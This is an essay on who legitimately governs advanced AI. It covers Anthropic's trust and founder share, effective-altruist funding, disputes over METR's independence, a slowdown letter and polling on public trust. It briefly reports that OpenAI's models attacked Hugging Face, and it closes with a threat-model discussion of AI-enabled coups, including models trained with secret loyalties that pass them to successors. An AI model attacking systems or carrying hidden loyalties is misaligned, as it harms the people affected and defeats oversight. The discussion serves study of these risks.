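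Many commentators described the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 as an attempted coup by effective altruists. Helen Toner had worked for an EA funder and Tasha McCauley had helped govern an EA charity, but the other two directors who voted for the dismissal had no such history, and it needed all four votes. EA money had helped put Toner on the board, but no public evidence shows that a funder asked her to vote as she did.

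### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI and wanted a different arrangement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why. Ordinary directors answer only to stockholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but nobody outside the company can make them do so. The founders therefore created a new kind of stockholder.

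The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. It holds Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the Trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how this power was to grow from one of five directors to two and eventually three. The trustees do not run the company and cannot dismiss the chief executive. If they object to a decision, they can advise against it or replace the directors they elect. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major steps.

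Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. All five had some connection with effective altruism or its money. Zach Robinson ran Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, Kanika Bahl led a charity that GiveWell recommended, and Neil Buddy Shah had worked at GiveWell. Jason Matheny ran RAND, which was receiving grants from Open Philanthropy.

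Of the earlier trustees, only Shah, who chairs the Trust, remains. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other members as of October: Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security. Fontaine's think tank has received grants from Open Philanthropy, but this shows only a shared funder. The effective-altruism movement has much less presence on the Trust than in 2023. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

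Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive, which raises a question about trustees' independence. A trustee may own no shares in the company, but one who hopes for a job there still has a reason to please its managers.

### A majority with gaps

Anthropic announced in 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had given directors chosen by the Trust a majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, but it lost its majority when one of the four resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by the stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could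 break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, he had the deciding vote on most questions that split the board evenly.

Anthropic's flotation changed the balance of voting power again. The first draft of its prospectus gave the founders no special share, but a later draft added one, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The seven founders jointly own the company that holds this single Class F share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the share 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, however many shares the public buys. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use it, and if they cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the other stockholders.

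| How directors reach the board | October 2026 | After the flotation |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust elects them alone | 4, with one seat vacant | 3 |
| The Trust nominates, and a board committee must consent | None | 1 |
| Other stockholders elect them | 3 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

Anthropic states in its prospectus that the Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and many news reports repeated this. But according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Trust nominates the seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt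 because the Trust's power makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee.

If the trustees came to believe that Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace three of the seven directors with people who shared their fears. Those three would still need a fourth vote to stop the release or dismiss Amodei, either from the seventh director or from one of those whom the founders had helped to elect. The three could also vote as they saw fit, because trustees choose directors but do not instruct them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, warns in La Nación that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

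This makes a sudden dismissal like Altman's much less likely, which will reassure investors who watched OpenAI nearly collapse. It also makes the Trust weakest when the founders are the problem. Most of the structure seems designed for disputes in which a large investor wants to cut safety spending and the founders resist. In that case, the Trust and the founders could easily defeat the investor together.

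Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what could end the Trust's power. The Trust's original design included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. In October, loops found no such provision in the company's charter, but the trust agreement, which might contain one, was not public. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. If so, they could do it by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

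The founders' share lasts until most of them have left. The Trust would then have more power than anyone else. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all the directors at once.

Until then, employees have their own votes on certain matters through another special class of stock, Class E. According to thezvi, an employee's share of those votes depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged the most therefore have the most say over whether the Trust keeps its powers.

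## Is philanthropic influence over AI policy legitimate?

Anthropic's employees appear to get a vote in return for their donations. Few other donors do, but political philosophers have long worried that large donors gain power over matters that affect everyone.

### The objection from political equality

The objection has three steps:

1. Large gifts buy influence over decisions that affect everyone.
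2. Nobody can vote the donors out.
3. Citizens of a democracy should have roughly equal influence over such decisions, so the donors' influence breaches political equality.

Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, has been open about wanting influence. In a 2023 CNBC interview, reposted by Newsio, he said he wanted later models to be evaluated for safety before release, and he had helped write a 12-point list of policies for American lawmakers to consider. Donors can also change what gets studied without speaking to a politician. "Nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is," Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

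Rob Reich explains in *Just Giving* (2018) why donors are hard to hold to account. A company that makes bad products loses customers and a politician who makes bad laws may lose office, but a foundation that makes bad grants can continue indefinitely. When John D. Rockefeller wanted Congress to charter his foundation, he eventually offered to let a group that included the US president and the chief justice veto his trustees. Congress still refused, and New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without that check.

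Taxpayers also bear part of the cost of many large gifts. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Boston College law professor Ray Madoff estimates that Elon Musk could save about $7 billion in tax by giving away roughly $10 billion of SpaceX shares through a charity.

Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can help people and still subordinate them, because the donor's judgement replaces their own. She would accept some loss of effectiveness for more equal relationships. In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), Theodore Lechterman objects that donors settle questions that citizens ought to settle together. Both books therefore challenge effective altruists even where their grants succeed. In Scharpf's terms, good results give output legitimacy, while their objections concern input legitimacy.

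The claim about equal influence needs qualification. A famous scientist has far more influence than most citizens, but few people think this wrongs anyone, because listeners can judge the scientist's arguments for themselves. Money is more troubling when it determines whose arguments anyone researches or hears. EA funders do not have that kind of control over AI policy, because AI companies supply plenty of rival advice. They come closer to such control in research on human extinction, where a few donors paid for much of the work for years.

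### Experiments that nobody else will pay for

Reich does not want to abolish foundations, because he thinks the freedom that makes them unaccountable also lets them run long and risky experiments. Companies avoid projects that won't pay, and politicians avoid those that won't show results before the next election. A foundation can try something for decades, and the public can then decide whether to adopt it.

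Donors funded tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models before governments had institutes to run them. According to METR, many developers have since adopted safety policies based on an approach it prototyped. METR also has a contract with the European AI Office and lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, so public bodies now pay for some of the work that donors first funded.

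Reich's defence works less well for campaigns. A national law has no control group, and people who think it a mistake must obey it anyway. Funding tests of a model's hacking skills is a kind of experiment. A donor who pays to get a bill passed is taking a side in politics, as other citizens may, but with much more money.

The defence also assumes that the money will be spent for the public. American foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year and file public tax returns. Neither duty applies to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace that Anthropic would not have to give anything away and could take the money back. Anthropic has sensibly promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving,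 but it has offered no one as much control over the fund as Rockefeller offered Congress over his foundation.

### Future people have no vote

Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Its supporters point out that those people cannot vote, lobby or sue, so even well-run elections will neglect them. A donor who pays for research on their behalf might therefore correct an inequality in political influence.

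Future people can't vote, but this doesn't show that wealthy donors should represent them. The donors appointed themselves, and the people they claim to represent can never dismiss them. An elected government can instead create an office to represent future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, whom ministers appoint under a law the Welsh legislature passed.

The argument is also less necessary for AI than for slower dangers. Many researchers whom EA funders support fear a catastrophe within years or decades, which would kill people who can vote now. If the researchers are right, they can appeal to those voters' own interests.

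### Knowing better is not a right to rule

EA funders can also reply that they only advise and that others decide. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) helps show how far this reply succeeds. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that they may therefore give orders, since anyone else can answer, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

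His reason is that power over people needs a justification they could all accept from any reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even a group chosen for its education might share a bias nobody has noticed.

A researcher who correctly estimates the risk from AI deserves to be heard, but has no right to be obeyed. Likewise, a general may understand drone swarms better than any politician, but his right to command comes from an elected government, which can remove him. A civil servant at the NSA who helps decide which models count as "covered" has that role because of a president's order, and skill in testing software gives no right to go beyond the order. Unlike EA researchers, generals and civil servants have an authorisation that somebody accountable can withdraw.

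Jason Brennan takes the opposite view in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions on serious matters, just as a defendant shouldn't suffer because a jury ignored the evidence. Few matters are more serious than the AI risks EA researchers write about. But applying Brennan's principle requires someone to decide who is competent, and AI experts dispute one another's judgement on these risks.

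Estlund's argument allows plenty of advice. He even accepted some inequality of influence in an earlier paper, *Political Quality* (2000), if it improved public debate enough. Research that a funder publishes with its data and the donor's name could meet that condition.

Advice becomes harder to defend when the person who receives it cannot check it. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cites a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's forums on AI. The paper treats this placement as proof of a direct channel of influence, but the placement proves only access, as do those of Horizon fellows. Heinrich could ask companies and universities for a second opinion, but a senator with fewer contacts might in practice leave the decision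 to the adviser.

### *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field's most influential approach rested on a moral outlook that few people share. They called it the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three ideas: that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits, that the best outcome contains the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters most. In their view, a small and unrepresentative group was using these ideas to decide which risks deserved attention and what the world should do about them.

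Cremer and Kemp also argued that researchers defined existential risk in ways that confused human extinction with the loss of a particular glorious future, and that they neglected established ways of assessing risk, which consider people's exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard. Such work, they feared, could lead governments to take extreme measures, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from why it would be bad, and they wanted a much wider public to discuss any policies that followed.

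Müller and Spielkamp make a related complaint about false precision. When longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, the result outweighs any harm to living people, though the 1% is expert opinion that only looks like a measurement.

One good reply is that concern about AI catastrophe doesn't need longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the lives of the present generation, justifies spending much more on prevention. They add that in politics, longtermists should advocate only what this analysis supports, because democratic governments should not impose heavy costs on citizens for the sake of the far future. This concedes much to Cremer and Kemp about politics but rejects the idea that the whole field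 depends on one moral theory. Cost-benefit analysis still requires estimating the probability of catastrophe, however, so the complaint about false precision still applies.

Another reply is that a narrow group may still be right. Its narrowness is a reason to check its conclusions rather than reject them, and many AI scientists outside the movement now share its fears. But people can only check those conclusions properly if they feel free to criticise them. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, they wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it, partly because of disagreements about whether EA funders would stop supporting them. They didn't claim that a funder had threatened them, but in a field with one dominant donor, people may keep quiet without any threat. To its credit, the movement offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of its ideas in 2022, though its own members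 ran the contest.

### METR and the Anthropic shares

In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed METR as an example of an independent evaluator, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that METR depended financially on Anthropic's share price. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. Protos did not verify the claim, but reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that the post drew nearly 5 million views.

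Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and early in 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit that Forbes did not name. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company. If the nonprofit kept all of it, a 0.8% stake would have been worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation and $12 billion when the company went public.

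Bass says that the shares went to Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation. Moskovitz has said that they are "entirely in our foundation". Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments into general categories, so it can't be used to check Bass's claim. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation. He may be right, but it makes little practical difference if Good Ventures has them, because Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

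The link between this money and METR is weaker. METR's public list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, Pew, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, gives no amounts, and includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, to which anyone might have contributed. So some of Moskovitz's money may have reached METR, but nobody has shown that METR depends on it. The charge fits Redwood Research better, because Open Philanthropy was a major early donor to it.

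METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a policy that allowed some donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that employees of frontier companies make or direct, which should exclude most of the money that Anthropic's staff have pledged. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens" to run their models. Protos reports that METR received $71 million in new commitments within six months, so it could probably withstand losing one displeased donor, unless that donor had promised most of the money.

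It is also unclear which findings a donor with Anthropic shares would want. They might like a reassuring report on Anthropic or an alarming one on OpenAI. Bass argues that alarming claims help Anthropic too, because they advertise how powerful its models are. But if he counts reassuring reports as evidence that METR is compromised and alarming ones as advertising, no report could count against his theory. METR's record is mixed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports in October but agreed that the risk was low.

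METR's personal ties to Anthropic are better documented than any financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Paul Christiano founded METR's parent organisation before becoming an Anthropic trustee. Anthropic had also hired Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, by February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

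Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks how people would feel if BP and Shell's shareholders funded the charities that paid for the companies' environmental inspectors. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many people would trust it less, even if every evaluator was honest. That affects METR's legitimacy in the descriptive sense but doesn't show that any of its findings are wrong.

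The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard for independence. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds that the standard lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies and overlooks pending job offers. The paper also points out that no such standard can stop an evaluator from worrying whether a company will invite it back. This last problem is the most serious for METR, which still depends on Anthropic for access. It does so even though Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

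Now that Anthropic is listed, Moskovitz and Tuna could have their nonprofit sell its shares in the company once any restrictions on early investors end, and announce the sale. Coefficient Giving already requires staff who investigate grants to disclose certain close relationships. But its definition of a "Coefficient Giving conflict" covers individuals' private interests, while the dispute about METR concerns a foundation's assets.

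### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories.

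The signatories explained that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Society might then need to "buy time", but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask it to slow anything yet.

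The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accuses effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organisational support. The Review links Guidelight's co-founder, Page Hedley, to effective-altruist conferences and to Longview Philanthropy, where he was a director. It also notes that Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bak-Coleman adds that Hedley once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

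These ties are real, and readers of the letter should know about them. But any petition with a thousand signatures needs an organiser, and the Review's account of the two nonprofits' role comes from a public acknowledgement. Bloomberg had also reported that the letter was circulating before it came out. Links between people can make almost anyone look suspicious. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and the military supplier Palantir, but that doesn't affect whether the newspaper's claims are true.

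Company executives signed the letter, and their role and interests deserve at least as much attention. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the effort publicly. Leading companies could gain from a government-organised slowdown, which might protect their position and reduce the antitrust risk of agreeing on one among themselves.

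The Review's best evidence of planning concerns a different event. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning from an account less than a week old. He had obviously spoken to the newspaper beforehand, as people who make public accusations often do. This doesn't show that anyone planned the letter six weeks earlier, or that its signatories were following a funder's wishes.

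Members of the supposed network also disagree in public, so having a common donor evidently does not guarantee that they agree on policy. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, attacked Anthropic in the autumn over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws, and thezvi reports that Amodei answered him at length.

The letter also has support from lawmakers, whom voters can remove. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to work together on pacing. They said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

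## Whom does the public trust to decide?

Pollsters usually ask Americans whom they trust on AI. They seldom ask who has the right to decide about it, which would measure legitimacy in the descriptive sense. Scientists and independent experts tend to rank first for trust, while Congress and the AI companies often rank low, but the order varies considerably with the question.

### Two early surveys

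In June 2018 YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who published the results in 2019, asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI, and to manage its development and use, in the public's best interests. Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49% in the US military. Scientific organisations, intelligence agencies and technology companies other than Facebook ranked somewhat lower. Federal and state governments and the United Nations ranked lower still, and Facebook came last.

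Respondents therefore trusted the military more than the federal government it belongs to, probably because of its general reputation, since few of them can have known much about military AI. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than four years and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic by almost eight years, so it is poor evidence of what Americans think now.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) describes a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,700 adults from February and March 2020. Respondents rated how much they trusted various groups "to keep society's best interest in mind during the development of AI technology". The share who mostly trusted a group or trusted it very much was 23.2% for university scientists, 17.8% for industry scientists, 9.5% for Facebook and 8.5% for Congress.

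These figures look low partly because the team did not count the middle answer, "somewhat trust", as trust, and many people chose it. Counting it raises university scientists to 62% and Congress to 35%, which puts Congress ahead of Facebook.

Trust in the White House depended heavily on party. During Trump's first term, 68.4% of Republicans and 27.4% of Democrats trusted it at least somewhat on AI. Respondents were probably judging Trump more than the office, so the result would be a bad guide to what powers a later president should have. The survey had no separate question on the armed forces and mentioned the Department of Defense only as an example of an agency that oversees AI, alongside the Department of Transportation.

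### RAND's question

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report on a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was for someone responsible, such as the US government or a nonprofit, to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% of respondents chose six or more and 48% chose ten.

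The RAND team then asked about increasingly capable AI systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents had to choose one of seven answers:

- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion, which may be right for many people. But others may have distrusted everyone on the list or wanted nobody to operate such systems, and without a "don't know" option, these groups can't be told apart. They put more emphasis on the two kinds of partnership, which together attracted more than half of the people who chose a substantive option. This describes those people fairly but leaves out those who chose "none of the above", the largest single group.

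The list also had no separate entry for the military or the legislature. Someone who trusted Congress but not the president could choose only "the US government", which includes both, or "none of the above".

The paper also uses answers about who should operate AI as evidence about who should oversee it, but a respondent might want private firms to operate AI and a government agency to inspect it, as with airlines. That person could reasonably have answered "private firms" and would then have looked like a supporter of self-regulation.

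Support for a multinational partnership may also depend on who the partners are, which the question did not specify. Most respondents thought it important that the United States lead the world in AI, and 72% rated their concern about China leading at six or more out of ten. Those who worried more about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Respondents might support a partnership with Britain and Japan but not one that included China.

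### Companies and politicians in recent polls

In the largest survey, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for Anthropic (2026), an AI company with a stake in the answer. Independent experts were the most trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, at 43%. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and AI companies 15%. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent a result so unflattering to its industry, though the strong support for regulation in the same survey suits its policy proposals.

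Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults in late May 2026. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. The general public came next with 47%, ahead of state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). The network published no comparable total for AI company chief executives, but 13% trusted them a lot and 34% not at all. When asked whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive, and 40% were not sure.

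People who used AI several times a day preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. They made up 18% of the sample, or about 270 people, so the lead is uncertain. Being familiar with AI might make people trust its makers, or people who already trust the makers might use AI more. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, and it gives the full results only to journalists who ask.

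Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*).

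A company can still have a good reputation as a business. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a Harris Poll ranking of the 100 most visible brands in America, according to The Washington Times (2026). But people may admire a company's products or its quarrel with the Pentagon without wanting it to decide how much danger they should face.

The same people who wanted federal standards had a low opinion of federal politicians' work on AI. In October, 57% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). In an AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*,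 2026). An NBC News survey of 1,000 voters earlier in the year also found that they trusted neither party to deal with AI adequately (The Washington Times, 2026). But people who think Congress is too lax probably want it to use its power rather than give it up.

There is less evidence about public trust in the Pentagon. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026, about three weeks after Hegseth announced the exclusion of Anthropic. It found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Republicans were in favour by 56% to 27% and Democrats against by 72% to 20%. Respondents split 45% to 44% on military surveillance with AI. These questions concern what the military should do with AI, so a person could oppose AI targeting and still think that generals or the president should decide.

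### How wording changes the ranking

In December 2025, within days of the end of Anthropic's survey, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry, which came last in Anthropic's survey, led with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

The results differ partly because the surveys offered different answers. Anthropic's survey included independent experts, and Fox's did not. Fox also listed Congress and the president separately. Together they received 35%, which would have put the federal government ahead of the industry if everyone who chose either had chosen a single option for both.

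In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 voters who should be responsible for regulating AI. Voters could give a great deal of responsibility to more than one body, and 54% gave it to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states (Fox News, 2026). The gap between the industry and the federal government is too small to mean much. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, because people can hold a factory responsible for preventing pollution without wanting it to write the pollution laws.

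| Survey | What people judged | Companies | Congress, president or federal government | Scientists or experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calice and colleagues, early 2020 | Trust to keep society's interest in mind | 9.5% (Facebook) to 14.9% (Amazon) | 8.5% (Congress) | 23.2% (university scientists) |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% (federal government) | 43% |
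| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI, one choice | 28% | 24% (Congress), 11% (president) | Not an option |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | 54% | 51% (federal government) | Not reported |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 13% ("a lot" only) | 36% (Congress, "a lot" or "some") | 54% ("a lot" or "some") |

The verb in a poll question can also affect the answers. Companies develop AI for a living, and in 2018 most of them did better than the government on a question about developing and managing it. Regulating AI sounds like a government's job. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters, commissioned by a think tank that favours caution, 82% said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). But the polls also differed in year, answer options and sponsor, so the verb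 cannot explain all of the difference. Zhang and Dafoe asked about building and managing AI separately and got similar results.

Question wording also affects poll results on state laws. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 voters in June 2025. Most preferred a national framework to regulation dominated by the states, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). Yet state governments did slightly better than Congress in both the Morning Consult poll and the December Fox poll. People may want a single set of rules but doubt that Congress will write good ones.

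### Trust is not consent

Many Americans seem to trust scientists' advice but still want a say in decisions. University scientists were the most trusted group in the Wisconsin survey, but only 22.3% of respondents agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public, and 64.6% wanted the public to have a say in how society applies research. The high scores of "independent experts" therefore do not overcome Estlund's objection to rule by experts. They are also weak evidence of support for EA-funded researchers, because none of these pollsters identified such researchers to respondents.

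People can also accept an authority they don't trust. In Anthropic's survey, only a fifth of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71% wanted government to be involved in AI's development and regulation. Voters whose candidate lost, for example, may distrust the winner and still think an elected government, which they can vote out, should make the rules.

Public trust in a government does not prove that it is legitimate. In a KPMG study of 17 countries, published in February 2023, 86% of respondents in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, as were 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, but only 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. The figures are old, and some Chinese respondents may have hesitated to criticise their government. Even sincere confidence does not give Chinese citizens a say in their government's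 decisions, because they cannot vote it out. If the survey is right, the Chinese government has more legitimacy in the descriptive sense than the British one, but this does not settle which has the better right to govern.

Much of this trust or distrust is also based on little knowledge. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they did not know enough to answer. Opinions like these could change quickly after an accident or a well-funded campaign.

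### What a better survey would ask

The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, asking them to consider arguments for and against AI regulation before saying which policies they supported. Between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against regulation, such as the risk of stifling innovation, but between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. After considering the arguments, 79% supported government certification of AI systems, and 78% supported government audits that could force companies to fix problems. This is better evidence than answers to a general question about trust, because respondents knew what the government would do with its power. The published results do not show which part of the government respondents wanted to hold these powers.

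A good survey would cover one decision at a time. For example, researchers could ask who should have the final say when a company wants to release a model that has failed a safety test. They could list Congress, the president, the Pentagon, a civilian agency, the company and a panel of outside evaluators as separate answers. They would also include "nobody should release it" and "don't know", so that they would not have to guess what "none of the above" meant. Another question could cover who should only advise, since many people who chose "independent experts" in other surveys may have wanted those experts to advise, not decide.

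Pollsters could also test how much trust depends on what people know about an actor. They could tell half the sample that a donor with shares in an AI company had helped pay the evaluators, then compare the two halves. In a 2018 experiment of this kind, Zhang and Dafoe found that information about the risks of an arms race with China slightly reduced support for military investment in AI.

To measure consent, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would accept decisions they disagreed with. For example, if a federal agency approved a model that they thought dangerous, or banned one that they used at work, would they treat the decision as binding while they tried to change it? The pollster would also have to ask whether their answer would be the same if the company or the Pentagon had made the decision.

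## Which actor is most likely to abuse control of advanced AI?

Every dictator so far has needed the help of soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse if they reject the dictator's right to decide. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled the machines could seize a country without persuading many others to take part. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

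Smaller abuses are more likely than a coup. A president might have AI read opponents' messages, or a company might train its model to favour its owner's politics. But a successful coup could remove everyone who could reverse it, so it deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

### Why coups have needed accomplices

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes military coups as coordination problems. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain, often by taking over a broadcasting station. A coup fails if enough people expect it to. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

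Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could weaken this check. Human staff feel some loyalty to the law and to their colleagues, but a leader could have AI staff that obeyed nobody else. Someone who helped train a model could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it worked normally until it had a chance to help that person. If that model then helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could keep the most capable model to itself, which would be like having an enormous staff of hackers, planners and weapons designers that nobody else could hire.

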